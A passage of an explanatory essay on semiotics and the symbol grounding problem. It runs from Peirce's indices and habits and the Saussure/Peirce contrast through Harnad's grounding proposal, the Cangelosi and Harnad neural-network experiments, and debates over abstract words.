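The first change concerned how thought refers to individual things. In a manuscript of 1881 that Short quotes, Peirce wrote that no proposition can be fully expressed in general terms alone. However much detail a speaker adds to "a strong wind from the west", the description could fit many winds, including one in a novel. In 1885 Peirce made the stronger claim that the actual world "cannot be distinguished from a world of imagination by any description". Something else has to indicate which world, and which thing in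 it, the speaker means. Words like "this" and "here" do this by directing attention to a thing without describing it.

Short connects the change with Peirce's work in logic. Peirce and his student O. H. Mitchell had developed a notation for "every" and "some", in which variables range over individuals much as pronouns pick them out. The notation needed signs that refer without describing, which Peirce classified as indices.

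If a thought can contain an index, it does not have to get its object from an earlier thought. Someone who feels a gust and thinks "that's a west wind" combines a general concept with an index that connects the thought to that particular wind. By 1903 Peirce was writing of a person's "first judgment" about what is before the senses, a possibility his early theory had ruled out. The judgment can still be wrong about the wind, because the person may apply the wrong concept to it.

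The break may not have been as sharp as Short's dates suggest. In an 1873 text in Marty's collection, Peirce already requires a sign to have "a real physical connection" with its object, giving the weathercock as an example, and adds that words are worthless as signs unless something connects them with things. Short knows that Peirce mentioned indices early, but argues that Peirce had not yet explained how they could pick out an individual without general ideas. This defence is plausible, since Peirce does not explain in the 1873 text what connects words with things.

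### Habits and the end of the series

Indices give the series a beginning but do not stop it from continuing for ever. Peirce took a step towards solving this problem in 1903, when he wrote that a sign needs only the capacity to produce an interpretant. The weathercock on the empty house is therefore a sign even if nobody ever looks at it. Short argues that this also removes the arbitrariness, because what the weathercock signifies now depends on its existing relation to the wind, so an interpretation that ignores this relation is mistaken. But if every possible interpretant is another sign, the theory still does not explain what meaning is.

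Short finds the solution in an unfinished article on pragmatism from 1907. Peirce accepts that a concept can be the interpretant of another concept, but denies that it can be the "ultimate" one, because a concept is itself a sign and needs an interpretant of its own. The ultimate interpretant is a habit. Short's example is an English speaker with poor French who reads *chat* and thinks "cat". The translation is correct, but it doesn't explain what it is to understand "cat", and at some point the explanation can't be another word.

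Someone who understands "the wind is in the west" expects smoke to drift east, looks for shelter on the east side of a wall, and sets a sail accordingly. A definition could list some of these expectations, but Peirce considered any verbal definition inferior to "the living definition that grows up in the habit". A habit is general, like a concept, because it covers countless occasions that have not yet arisen. Unlike a concept, it can guide action without further interpretation.

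Short distinguishes this ultimate interpretant from the final interpretant. The final interpretant is the ideal result of interpretation, while an ultimate interpretant is any interpretant that is not another sign. Even a false belief about the wind has an ultimate interpretant, since the person who holds it is ready to act on it. Peirce's wording makes the two easy to confuse, because in 1909 he described the final interpretant as the conduct to which a sign would lead any mind.

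However, a habit does not obviously have an object. Something must make the sailor's habit about the wind rather than, for example, the weathercock. Short argues that purpose does this, because the habit serves aims, such as getting home, whose success depends on the wind. This brings his reading of Peirce close to the views of philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, who explain representation by what a state is for.

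### Who disputes this reading

Scholars disagree about whether Peirce abandoned the endless series. Liszka and David Savan, another Peirce scholar, find it in all his accounts. They treat interpretants as translations, and Savan suggested that Peirce should have called the interpretant the "translatant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the middle position that Peirce dropped the claim that infinitely many signs precede each sign, but never explicitly gave up infinite semiosis, which became less prominent. The philosopher Cheryl Misak, in a review also titled *Peirce’s Theory of Signs*, sides with Short and praises his account of how Peirce recognised and corrected the early flaws.

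The texts partly support each side. In a dictionary entry of 1902, Peirce wrote that the interpretant becomes a sign in turn "and so on ad infinitum", and that a sign is at least imperfect if the series ends. Short dates the decisive change to 1907, so this entry does not count against his reading. A definition of 1910 in Marty's collection fits it less well, because Peirce again describes the interpretant as "another sign". Peirce may have had only ordinary verbal signs in mind, but he does not say so. Short also admits to filling gaps, choosing among variants and making a few corrections to get a coherent theory. His reading is therefore more convincing as an account of how Peirce's theory can avoid the regress than as proof that Peirce finally rejected it.

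## How do the two accounts differ, and what would each ask of a machine?

Saussure asked what makes something a unit of a particular language, while Peirce asked how one thing comes to represent another. Most of the differences in the table follow from these two questions.

| | Saussure | Peirce |
|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | Two: signifier and signified | Three: representamen, object and interpretant |
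| Place of the referent | Outside the sign | One of the three terms, as the object |
| Source of meaning | Differences from the other signs of the language | The sign's relation to its object, and the thoughts, actions and habits it can produce |
| Role of an interpreter | A community of speakers maintains the system, and no single speaker can change it | The sign must be able to produce an interpretant, even if nobody ever reads it |
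| Scope beyond language | A general science of signs, with linguistics as its main branch | Signs of every kind, including smoke, portraits and weathercocks |
| Change over time | Values shift when the community's usage shifts | Each interpretation can lead to further signs and new habits |

Peirce's model differs from Saussure's by more than the addition of an object, because a signified and an interpretant are different kinds of thing. The signified is half of the sign, and French speakers share it before any of them speaks. The interpretant is what Peirce calls the sign's "proper significate effect" (quoted in *A Perfusion of Signs*), and it can differ from one reader to the next. Peirce also has no counterpart to Saussure's concept of value, the way one word limits what another can mean, as "mutton" does for "sheep".

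### "Zebra" in a program

Suppose a small program about animals stores the token "zebra" with a rule that links it to "horse" and "stripes". When a user asks which animal has stripes, the program prints "zebra".

The program handles signifiers well, since it keeps "zebra" distinct from "zebu", much as French speakers keep r distinct from their other sounds. It handles values less well, because for Saussure losing one word changes the value of its neighbours, but if the programmer deletes "donkey", the entry for "zebra" stays the same. The entries only copy a few relations that English speakers settled without the program. The program also seems to lack a signified, although a follower of Saussure could argue that a large enough set of contrasts amounts to one. A program whose entries all shifted when one of them changed would fit Saussure's account better, but that account gives no reason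 to require a camera or any contact with a zebra.

On Peirce's account, the word "zebra" on the screen is a representamen, zebras are its object, and the user who reads it and thinks of zebras supplies the interpretant. This is a complete sign, but the program only carries it, as the weathercock does for the sailor. To use the sign, the program would need some connection between its token and actual zebras, since Peirce held that no description can distinguish the actual world from an imaginary one. It would also need its own interpretant. It prints "stripes" in response to "zebra", but it would print "spots" if the programmer had typed that instead.

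A camera would help connect the machine's tokens to objects. If a detector outputs "zebra" whenever a zebra walks past, the token becomes an index, and a person watching the screen can read it as the sailor reads the weathercock. The machine still has no interpretant until the token changes how the machine responds to zebras, such as by making a driverless truck brake. Even then, someone could argue that the braking serves the owner's purposes and not the truck's.

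### Three meanings of "symbol"

People who disagree about whether a machine has symbols often use the word in different senses. For Harnad, the token "zebra" is a symbol because the program manipulates it by its shape. For Peirce, it is a symbol because a habit or convention leads people to take it as standing for zebras. A symbol can therefore be meaningless in Harnad's sense but not in Peirce's. Saussure would not call the token a symbol, because for him a symbol has some natural tie to what it signifies. Peirce would class Saussure's symbols partly as icons.

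The AI researcher Luc Steels blames computer scientists for much of the muddle. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, separates "c-symbols", the symbols of computer science, from "m-symbols", the meaning-oriented symbols of the humanities and social sciences. In the programming language LISP, a symbol is an address in memory that leads to a printable name and perhaps to a value, a function or a list of properties. A programmer could rename ZEBRA as X17 throughout, and the program would run as before. Someone can also write a neural network in LISP, using c-symbols everywhere, without settling whether the network has any m-symbols. (A c-symbol is not quite Harnad's formal symbol either. Harnad requires that someone be able to interpret the whole system, whereas a LISP symbol may only count how often a loop has run.)

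Steels thinks a robot could already use m-symbols in the early 1970s. Shakey, a mobile robot, could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. To do this, it had to parse the sentence, build a model of what it perceived, and make a plan. But its designers had decided what counted as "big" and as a "pyramid" and programmed the links, so Steels grants Searle that the meanings came from people.

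### Peirce on logical machines

Peirce knew of machines that manipulated formal symbols. The English logician William Stanley Jevons built one in 1870, and Allan Marquand of Princeton later built a better one. A user entered premises with keys, and the machine displayed the combinations of letters that remained possible.

In *Logical Machines* (1887), Peirce explains that whatever relation the reasoning depends on must also hold between parts of a reasoning machine. To get from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C", the builder connects the parts so that event A causes event B, and B causes C. A then leads to C without a further connection. By this standard every machine reasons, and Peirce even included a chemist's flasks among them.

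Peirce nevertheless found "two inherent impotencies" in all machines. A machine has no initiative, so it cannot find its own problems or choose between procedures. Its capacity is also fixed, whereas a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can always go further. His example was a theorem about ten lines in a plane whose proof takes 70 or 80 steps, and he asked how a machine could ever find its way through them. This part of his argument has dated badly, because computers now find much longer proofs and choose the steps themselves.

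A machine's lack of initiative may still matter. Peirce did not consider it a defect, because "we do not want it to do its own business, but ours". But if Short is right that a habit gets its object from the purpose it serves, then a machine with no purpose of its own has nothing to make its states about zebras. Peirce does not draw this conclusion himself. His essay is about reasoning, and he never complains that the machines fail to understand their letters.

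In *Reasoning and Instinct*, an undated manuscript, Peirce argues that a machine that follows a fixed principle does not reason, because it cannot notice that the principle is faulty. People who reason stand ready to criticise their method and improve it. He does not require a reasoning machine to be conscious, and thinks that refusing to call a machine a reasoner merely because it lacks consciousness would waste a useful word. He allows that a machine might be built to correct its own defects, and he sees traces of self-criticism in sheep that learn not to eat poisonous hellebore. Programs that learn from their errors partly meet his condition, though Peirce also wanted reasoners to criticise their own criticisms.

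In *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded*, the semiotician Winfried Nöth (2008) treats purpose as the requirement that computers don't meet. He relies on Peirce's distinction between efficient causes, which bring about the next event by force, and final causes, which are purposes or general results that can come about in many ways. He holds that computers work only by efficient causes. If a fault makes a computer launch a missile, the computer causes deaths but has no purpose of killing anyone.

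The example shows only that an accident has no purpose, which is less than Nöth needs. Nöth also quotes a 1902 passage in which Peirce says his faculty of discussion is as much in his inkstand as in his brain, because he could not go on without either. Nöth takes this to mean that neurons, too, are only efficient causes of thought. But if people have purposes even though their neurons are only efficient causes, we cannot conclude that a computer has no purposes because its circuits are only efficient causes.

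### Konderak's case for machines as sign users

*On a Cognitive Model of Semiosis* (Konderak, 2015) argues that some programs already use signs in Peirce's sense. It describes agents built with SNePS, a system that stores an agent's beliefs as a network of nodes and labelled links. When an agent reads "Russia is a big country", it creates a node for Russia, attaches the word to it, and connects it to what it has stored about big countries. If it later reads the phrase "the country that *War and Peace* is about", it connects the phrase to the same node only if it has already stored that the novel is about Russia. Otherwise, it creates a new node.

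Konderak is answering two critics. One, the philosopher James Fetzer, argues that the marks in a computer mean something only to its users. The numerals on a pocket calculator, for example, stand for numbers only to the person using it. Fetzer holds that a sign must affect a system's behaviour because of what it stands for, through resemblance, cause and effect, or habitual association, and he thinks computers lack these connections.

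Konderak replies that a sentence does make a difference to a SNePS agent, since it restructures the network and can change what the agent does. Such agents can also have sensors, and even symbols supplied by a programmer could come to refer. Konderak imagines a newly made, exact replica of a person. The replica's words would refer to nothing at first but would come to refer after some time in the world, and Konderak asks why the same could not happen to a machine.

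The other critic, Claus Emmeche, objects that AI systems pair words with a fixed set of stored symbols, whereas Peirce saw interpretation as an open-ended process. Konderak calls this description of AI outdated because these agents add, revise and delete nodes as they learn.

The answer to Emmeche seems right. The answer to Fetzer is incomplete, because pressing a key also changes a calculator's internal state, and reading "Russia is a big country" would restructure the network in the same way even if Russia didn't exist. Sensors could make a difference here, but Konderak doesn't think the case depends on them. On this view, an agent could use signs while living in "a world of their dreams".

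In Konderak's mapping of the network to Peirce's terms, the word "Russia" is the representamen, the node attached to it is the object, and the surrounding network is the interpretant. But Peirce's dynamic object would be Russia itself. The node is at most the immediate object, which is Russia as the agent represents it. If the node were the only object, nothing outside the network could make the agent's beliefs false. Konderak also holds that a node gets its meaning only from its place among the other nodes, which is closer to Saussure's concept of value than to anything in Peirce's later work.

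### The semiotic triangle

Roboticists who borrow from Peirce usually take the object to be something in the world. Vogt (2001), in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, draws a triangle of form, meaning and referent, and notes that Peirce called these the representamen, the interpretant and the object. Steels draws a similar figure with a symbol, a concept and an object, and also credits Peirce.

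The figure probably owes more to C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards, who published a triangle in 1923 with "symbol", "thought or reference" and "referent" at its corners. They chose "referent" because "thing" suggested only material objects, and they complained that Saussure had ignored what signs stand for. The link to Vogt is an inference, since he takes the definitions from a 1994 text on semiotics by Daniel Chandler, but the vocabulary and layout make it a fairly safe one.

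Peirce's interpretant is the sign's effect. Ogden and Richards put a thought in that corner of the triangle instead, though for them hearing a word still causes the listener to perform an act of referring. In Vogt's robots, the corner holds the meaning, which is a category in memory. The robot stores a prototype, a list of typical sensor values, and the category covers every reading closer to this prototype than to any other. The category can exist before the robot hears the word, and it stays in memory afterwards.

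Peirce's terms make it possible to separate misreading a sign from responding badly to it, but a stored category covers only the misreading. The robot can match the wrong category to a thing, but the triangle has no place for what the robot then does. Some of Peirce's account remains, because a category resembles a habit of sorting, and Steels's figure includes a "method", such as a classifier, for deciding whether a concept applies to an object. Steels also thinks that a feature is meaningful only if it matters in some way, as colour matters to someone picking mushrooms if it distinguishes the poisonous ones. This is close to Peirce's late view, but it is not in the triangle.

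Vogt calls a sign with a form, a meaning and a referent a "semiotic symbol" if the link between its form and its meaning is conventional. He argues that such a symbol is "per definition grounded" because it has an intrinsic relation with its referent. In *Anchoring of semiotic symbols* (2003), Vogt describes the relation to the real world as implicit.

Neither wording solves Harnad's problem. Defining a symbol to include its relation to what it refers to doesn't show how to construct that relation, which Vogt says "remains a hard problem". The definition does change what an engineer tries to build. The engineer has the robot develop categories and names together, as Vogt's robots do in their naming games, instead of starting with a finished token and looking for something to attach it to.

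The definition also fails to capture what Harnad means by "grounded". The word "zebra" on a printed page has a form, a meaning and a referent, so it qualifies as a semiotic symbol. Yet Harnad calls this kind of mark ungrounded, because the meaning is in the reader's head. The triangle includes a meaning but no indication of whose it is. In Vogt's experiment the category belongs to the robot because of how the robot acquired it, not because the definition requires it.

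### From index to symbol

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon draws a different lesson from Peirce. In a chapter of *The Symbolic Species Evolved* (edited by Schilhab, Stjernfelt and Deacon), he argues that being arbitrary does not by itself make a label a symbol. A rat can learn that pressing a bar brings water when a bell rings. The bell is arbitrary, since a light would work as well, but it is only an index, because the rat relies on its regular pairing with water. By the same reasoning, if a robot outputs "zebra" whenever its camera detects one, the word is an index for the robot, even though it is a symbol for English speakers.

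Deacon holds that people can interpret something as a symbol only by way of indices, and as an index only by way of icons. In his example of a wax seal on a letter, the reader sees that the impression has the shape of a ring, then infers that the ring's owner pressed it into the wax. To take the seal as a sign of rank, the reader must also know who is entitled to such a ring. That knowledge comes from a system of conventions. For words, much of the system consists of other words, related as in a dictionary or thesaurus.

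This system lets people talk about zebras when none are present, but a word alone no longer picks out anything in particular. "Smooth" by itself only brings a property to mind. Someone who says it while running a hand along a table has said something about the table. Deacon suggests that the subject of a sentence picks out what is being described, as the hand does, and that many rules of grammar come from the need to keep symbols close to the indices that give them reference.

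If Deacon is right, Harnad's question of how symbols become grounded has the order backwards. Raczaszek-Leonardi and Deacon (2018) suggest in *Ungrounding symbols in language development* that the way researchers pose the problem may be part of what makes it so hard. According to *Language Development From an Ecological Perspective*, a companion paper from the same year, infants first meet words as part of what people are doing together, like any other action or gesture, so these words are grounded from the start. The difficulty is to explain how they gain symbolic properties, which the paper calls the "ungrounding" problem.

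This fits children better than it fits a hand-written program, whose tokens were never attached to anything and so have no attachment to loosen. It applies more directly to robots that learn labels for what they see.

Scholars dispute whether Deacon's account is faithful to Peirce. *The semiotic life cycle and The Symbolic Species* (2015) reports considerable criticism from Peirce scholars, most often of how Deacon applies the division into icon, index and symbol. In *Why Peirce matters*, De Villiers (2007) defends Deacon against Cowley, who thought Deacon pictured brains as processing words as tokens. Peirce's definition of a symbol requires a habit of interpretation but does not mention a system of other symbols. Deacon's use of such a system is closer to Saussure, and it may be best to read his account as a combination of the two. On that reading, indices first connect a word with zebras,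 and the word's relations to other words then let people use it when no zebras are present.

In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the roboticist Angelo Cangelosi (2011) found the same gap in robotics. He judged that researchers had made good progress on how an agent links words to things and how a group comes to share those links, but had not solved how an agent gets from labels to relations between symbols. Several robot models assumed grammatical categories from the outset. Robots that run on language models now have many such relations, but they get them from text that people wrote rather than by developing them from their own labels, so they do not show how an agent makes that transition.

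## Can symbols get their meaning from perception?

Harnad proposed that perception connects a limited set of symbols to the world, and that all other symbols get their connection from descriptions built out of that set. In his 1990 design, copies of sensory input let a system tell things apart, feature detectors let it sort things into named categories, and strings of those names describe further categories. The design therefore covers the move from labels to relations between symbols, a step that Cangelosi later found missing in robotics.

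### Telling horses apart and knowing that they are horses

Harnad begins with two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Someone can do this with two animals without knowing what either is. Identification is giving the same response, usually an arbitrary name, to every member of a category.

Harnad thinks a system needs only iconic representations to discriminate between inputs. These are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. They are called "iconic" because they preserve that shape, but they are not signs in Peirce's sense. The system lays one copy over another and registers the mismatch, so it doesn't need an observer inside the head to look at them.

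Icons alone are not enough to identify things. The many shapes that horses cast, for example, blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys. Storing more icons would not help, because the system would still need a way to sort the icons of horses from the rest. Harnad grants that icons might be enough in a world where nothing looked halfway between one kind of thing and another.

Identification therefore needs categorical representations. A filter discards most of the icon and keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they could be confused with. Evolution may have supplied some of these filters, but Harnad thinks people learn most of them. He suggests that a neural network could learn them too. It would receive icons, respond with names, and adjust its connections after each correction until it could tell horses from donkeys.

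Some philosophers and psychologists doubted that all members of a category share such features. Wittgenstein argued that nothing is common to all games, and others extended the point to categories like "horse". Harnad replied that nobody had looked for the features properly and that introspection was the wrong way to find them. Neural networks now recognise horses in photographs, so he was right that a system can learn to sort them by appearance. However, a network may rely on a weighted mixture of clues, none of which is present in every horse.

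### From names to "zebra"

Once a system reliably responds "horse" to horses, its word has a connection to horses that doesn't depend on an interpreter. But Harnad calls a set of such names "an inert taxonomy". The system has shown no command of "this", "a" or "is", so we can't assume that its "horse" is short for "this is a horse". It cannot combine the name with others to say something true or false. Deacon would say that such a name is still an index.

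To get further, the system has to string names together into statements about what belongs to what. Suppose it has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience. Someone can then give it a new name by description alone:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

In Harnad's example, the system represents a zebra as just a string of symbols, "horse" & "stripes". Unlike the symbols in an entry in his Chinese dictionary, which lead only to more symbols, "horse" and "stripes" are each connected to a detector. "Zebra" inherits their grounding, so a system that has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight by checking whether both detectors respond.

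Harnad claims only that some words must be basic, not that "horse" and "stripes" are among them. How many words are basic is a separate question. People can also revise a category after naming it. The rest of the vocabulary comes from combining the basic words, with the help of logical words such as "not" and "all". Harnad adds these logical words in a footnote but does not say how a system would acquire them.

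A symbol system grounded in perception is no longer an ordinary one, because both the shape of the token and what horses look like limit what it can do with "horse". In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993), Harnad concedes that a system under both constraints may not fit the technical definition of a symbol system.

### Teaching networks new words

Harnad and others tested this scheme on small neural networks. They also looked for categorical perception, an effect in which members of the same category seem more alike, and members of different categories less alike, than their physical differences would suggest. For example, a shade of blue and a shade of green are easier to tell apart than two equally different shades of green. People who learn new categories in the laboratory show similar effects. Harnad suspected that this warping of similarity makes it possible to draw a boundary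 and attach a name.

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000), in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, trained ten networks on 256 images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in various sizes and positions. Each network had a "retina" of 49 units and six further units for names. Both fed into five hidden units, which in turn drove a matching set of output units. Training had three stages:

- The network saw each image and learned to produce the largest example of the same shape. This took 10,000 passes through the images.
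- It learned to produce the shape's name as well, in 2,000 passes.
- It received names without images, and learned in 1,000 passes that "circle" and "square" go with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric".

The researchers call the first two stages "sensorimotor toil" because the network learns from examples and corrections. They call the third "symbolic theft" because the network acquires a category without learning it from examples. This theft usually harms no one, since people who share knowledge still have it.

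Categorical perception appeared during the toil. Each image produces a pattern of activity across the network's five hidden units, and the distance between two patterns measures how differently the network represents the images. The spread within a category fell from 0.315 before training to 0.2 after the first stage and 0.172 after the second. The average distance between categories rose from 0.15 to 1.14 and then to 1.16. Most of this change therefore came from learning to sort the shapes, and attaching names added little.

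The researchers then showed the networks images alone, to test whether they would apply "symmetric" to shapes they had never seen paired with that word. The networks chose correctly between "symmetric" and "asymmetric" 92 per cent of the time. Control networks that had skipped the second stage, and so had never learned to name the shapes from images, were correct 63 per cent of the time. The new word acquires a link to images through words that already have one, an effect the researchers call grounding transfer.

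The comparison is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A network that got one circle wrong also tended to get them all wrong, so the 2,560 answers are not 2,560 separate tests. Counting networks is fairer. Eight of the ten trained networks met the standard for success, but so did three of the ten controls. Cangelosi and colleagues explain that circles and squares had already moved close together during the first stage, before the networks had learned any names.

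A second experiment avoids much of this difficulty and tests Harnad's example. The networks learned to name horses, turtles, stripes and spots from images. They then learned from names alone that "horse" with "stripes" is "zebra", and that "turtle" with "spots" is "sportoise", an invented animal. When they first saw a striped horse and a spotted turtle, eight of the ten networks named both correctly at least half the time, and none of the controls did. The researchers report 83 per cent correct answers, against 7 per cent for the controls. The 7 per cent looks like a mistake, because their results for the individual control networks average about 36 per cent. Four of those controls named every zebra correctly and no sportoise, as they would if they called everything a zebra. The count of successful networks still supports grounding transfer.

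Riga, Cangelosi and Greco (2004), in *Symbol Grounding Transfer with Hybrid Self-Organizing/Supervised Neural Networks*, changed how the categories form. They used 81 images, which showed squares, crosses or groups of four dots, each in red, green or blue and in nine positions. They kept back three of the nine combinations of shape and colour for the test. One part of the network first arranged the images by similarity on a two-dimensional map, without names or corrections. A second part then learned the words for colours and shapes from the map. Finally, the network received descriptions without images, such as "DAX" described as "red" and "square".

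Thirty networks trained in this way named 89.7 per cent of the 27 unseen images correctly. So categories can begin to form before anyone names them, although Taddeo and Floridi argue in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* that even here the trainer supplies the meaning. The descriptions were also very simple, each joining a colour and a shape with an implied "and".

Harnad left movement out in 1990, assuming that what held for the senses would also hold for action. Cangelosi (2006) extended the method to action with a simulated robot, which learned basic actions by imitation and then more complex ones from verbal instructions.

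### The mushroom world

Descriptions may also explain why language was worth evolving. Cangelosi and Harnad (2000), in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, simulated foragers on a grid of 400 cells with 40 mushrooms. A forager should eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the position of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should do both and return later, because more of the same kind will grow there. Three other features are irrelevant.

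A small neural network controlled each forager and learned during the forager's life. At the end of each generation, the 20 fittest of the 100 foragers left five offspring each. The offspring inherited slightly mutated copies of the connections their parents had been born with, but nothing their parents had learned. After 200 generations, the foragers could find mushrooms and could learn by toil when to eat them, when to mark them, and which calls to make. The researchers then added a second stage of life, in which foragers learned when to return. Toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features. Thieves did not receive the features and had to learn from the calls of other foragers, so that "eat" together with "mark" came to mean "return".

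On average, the best thieves returned correctly to 54.7 mushrooms and the best toilers to 44.1. When the researchers mixed the two groups in equal numbers, thieves made up the whole population in fewer than ten generations. Theft also further warped the similarities between mushrooms. Mushrooms worth returning to lay farther from every other kind in the thieves' networks than in the toilers'.

The result depends on assumptions that favour hearsay. Every mushroom of a given kind came with the same call, so the thieves did not have to ignore irrelevant features or deal with mistaken or dishonest neighbours. They also learned through the same error correction as the toilers and over an equally long stage of life, whereas a person can learn that a zebra is a striped horse by hearing it once. The simulation shows that consistent labels are easier to learn from than features mixed with irrelevant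 ones. This advantage is plausibly part of why language is useful, but it does not show why language evolved.

The mushroom simulation also fails a standard that Harnad had set seven years earlier. He wrote that a network's input must be the sensory pattern itself, and that the network grounds nothing if its input is a description of a scene that people have to interpret. The foragers received five binary digits, each showing whether a feature was present. The images of shapes and zebras come closer to the standard, but they were still simulated, not recorded from real objects by a sensor.

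### The Total Turing Test

Harnad never claimed that a toy network would have fully grounded symbols. He notes that people can discriminate, manipulate, identify and describe the things around them, and can produce and respond to descriptions of them. A model that could do all of this as people do would pass his Total Turing Test. The ordinary Turing Test compares a machine with a person through written messages alone, so a system could in principle pass it just by manipulating symbols. To pass the Total Turing Test, the machine must also be a robot that interacts with objects as we do, in ways that fit what it says about them. For example, if it says that the cat is on the mat, it must be able to find the cat.

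Harnad requires a model to reproduce the whole range of human abilities because many mechanisms could reproduce a small part of it. A network that names four shapes may have little in common with anything in a human head. As a model reproduces more of what people can do, fewer designs will work, and success becomes better evidence that the design is right.

Harnad has been less consistent about what passing the test would establish. In the 1990 paper, he says that the symbols of such a robot would have intrinsic meaning, though perhaps not felt meaning. In 1993, he says that even this robot might have no intrinsic meanings, and that nobody can prove grounding necessary or sufficient for meaning. He is "merely betting" that a robot with all our capacities would have a mind. The later position is easier to defend, since a behavioural test cannot detect a feeling. But it also means that grounding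 provides only a connection between symbols and things that works without an interpreter.

### Is the sensory layer about anything?

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate sensorimotor from referential grounding, and so they object that Harnad's proposal only moves the problem from symbols to icons and feature detectors. If these represent horses, something must explain how, and if they don't, it is unclear how they could give the word "horse" its meaning. Resemblance might connect an icon to a horse, but then resemblance would ground the icon, and the theory would have to explain how.

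Harnad agrees that the sensory layers have no meaning of their own, and that an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. But he denies that this leaves a gap, because the link between the detector and horses is "a purely causal connection". Light from the horse reaches the eye, and past dealings with horses have changed the system so that this pattern of light triggers the name. This happens without anyone interpreting anything, just as Peirce's weathercock responds to the wind whether or not anyone looks at it.

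The causal answer does not depend on the icons being analog. *Grounding analog computers*, a commentary on Harnad, points out that people impose interpretations on continuous quantities just as they do on digital ones. On this view, a digital camera could connect a symbol to the world as well as an eye does, because the connection depends on the object affecting the system.

A cause alone does not explain how a symbol can be misapplied. Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, use the example of someone who mistakes a pattern of shadows at night for a person. If a symbol means whatever triggers it, then this symbol means "person or pattern of shadows", and the observer has made no mistake. The examples used in learning do not fix the meaning either, because any finite set of examples fits many concepts, including "person not in camouflage". Counting only clear cases does not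 solve the problem, because choosing them already requires knowing what the symbol means. Daylight is a good condition for detecting people, but night is a good condition for detecting people-or-shadows.

Harnad replied by returning to his mushroom example. In it, edible and poisonous kinds look alike, and a forager calls the edible ones "mushrooms" and the poisonous ones "toadstools". If the forager eats what it took for a mushroom and falls ill, it has made an error, and the illness helps train its detectors. No outside interpreter has to decide that it was wrong. Harnad added that psychologists only have to explain how people sort things as they do, and can ignore what mushrooms "really" are.

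The reply shows how a system can be wrong by its own standards, but those standards come from the forager's need for food, not from its perception, much as Short had to bring in purpose to give Peirce's habits an object. The reply also leaves the meaning of "mushroom" partly open. The word could refer to a species, to anything nourishing or to anything with a certain look, and as long as these coincide, the forager would succeed and fail in the same cases whichever it meant.

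Harnad's own example of gold makes it hard to ignore what things really are. In a footnote to the 1990 paper, he discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's suggestion that people might have first applied the word "gold" to fool's gold. Harnad writes that even if every sample so far had been fool's gold, "gold" would still be the right word for what people had been trying to pick out. But then their detectors would never have responded to gold. Something besides the detectors and their causal history with samples must have made the word refer to gold, and Harnad's account does not include it. The causal answer is therefore a good reply to the charge that grounding needs an interpreter, but it is an incomplete account of reference.

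### Goodness, truth and beauty

Harnad's scheme seems more convincing for words like "horse" than for words like "justice", because justice has no characteristic look or sound. Cangelosi and Harnad nevertheless write that a network of descriptions leads from "horse" and "zebra" to "goodness", "truth" and "beauty". They do not explain how. In the 1993 paper, Harnad left these three words to the reader "as an exercise".

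Harnad worked out one extreme case, the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. Nobody could ever observe one, but its name is grounded if "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in the description are grounded. The example shows that a word can be grounded even if its users have never encountered its referent, and even if it has no referent.

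"Peekaboo unicorn" has a definition, but Christiansen and Chater doubt that most words do. They argue that if words for nonexistent things get their meaning from definitions, then every word must have a definition. Otherwise we could learn that something exists just by noticing that its name has no definition, which would be absurd. Yet the psychologists they cite broadly agree that everyday concepts do not have definitions. Even "striped horse" does not define "zebra", since it also fits a horse painted with stripes.

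Harnad can accept much of this. His theory requires only descriptions good enough to pick things out, and he expects people to revise them. "Striped horse" would let a visitor to a zoo find the zebra, and the visitor could learn about painted horses later. Harnad also points out that people sort true sentences from false ones and good things from bad, and asks what evidence there is that they do so in a radically different way from sorting horses. But when people judge whether a decision was just, they consider who deserved what and why someone acted. A string of grounded names might capture this, but nobody in this debate has produced one to show that the proposal works for abstract words.

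Others have tried to show how abstract words could get their meaning from experience without definitions. In a model by Michael Mayo, which Taddeo and Floridi describe, an agent forms its categories to carry out particular tasks. It might use "victory" for chess, tennis, war and love, and the general meaning comes from what these uses share. This explains why "victory" can apply to events that look different, but not how the agent recognises what a checkmate and a successful courtship have in common, which seems to be the hard part.

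The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou went further in 1999 with a theory of "perceptual symbol systems". He built concepts out of perception itself, whereas Harnad's scheme puts an arbitrary name at the end of a chain of filters. When someone looks at many cars, they attend to the doors, wheels and engines, and the brain stores traces of these experiences within a common frame. Barsalou called this a simulator, because it can partly re-enact the experience of a car when none is present. People can combine simulators to imagine something new, such as a horse with stripes. They can also apply a simulator to a thing in front of them, which amounts to a judgement that may be false.

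Barsalou explained abstract concepts partly through people's experience of their own mental activity. Suppose someone says there is a cup on the table. The hearer imagines the scene, looks at the table and compares the two. On Barsalou's account, people gain a basic grasp of "true" by experiencing many successful comparisons like this one, even though truth has no appearance.

This improves on leaving truth unexplained, because it specifies which experiences matter. It fits statements about cups better than statements about infinite sets or the distant past, where there is no scene to compare. A comparison can also seem to succeed when the statement is false, as when the cup is a painted cardboard copy, and people who discover this understand that the statement was false all along. Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection also applies to Barsalou's theory, since a re-enacted experience of a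 cup is still in the head, and its likeness to cups does not by itself make it about them.

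## How many words must be learned from experience before definitions can supply the rest?

Harnad's scheme requires some words to be basic but does not specify how many. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, later tried to count them in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014). They found sets of 373 to 1,396 words from which a reader could in principle learn every other word in an English dictionary through definitions alone.

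### Dictionaries as graphs

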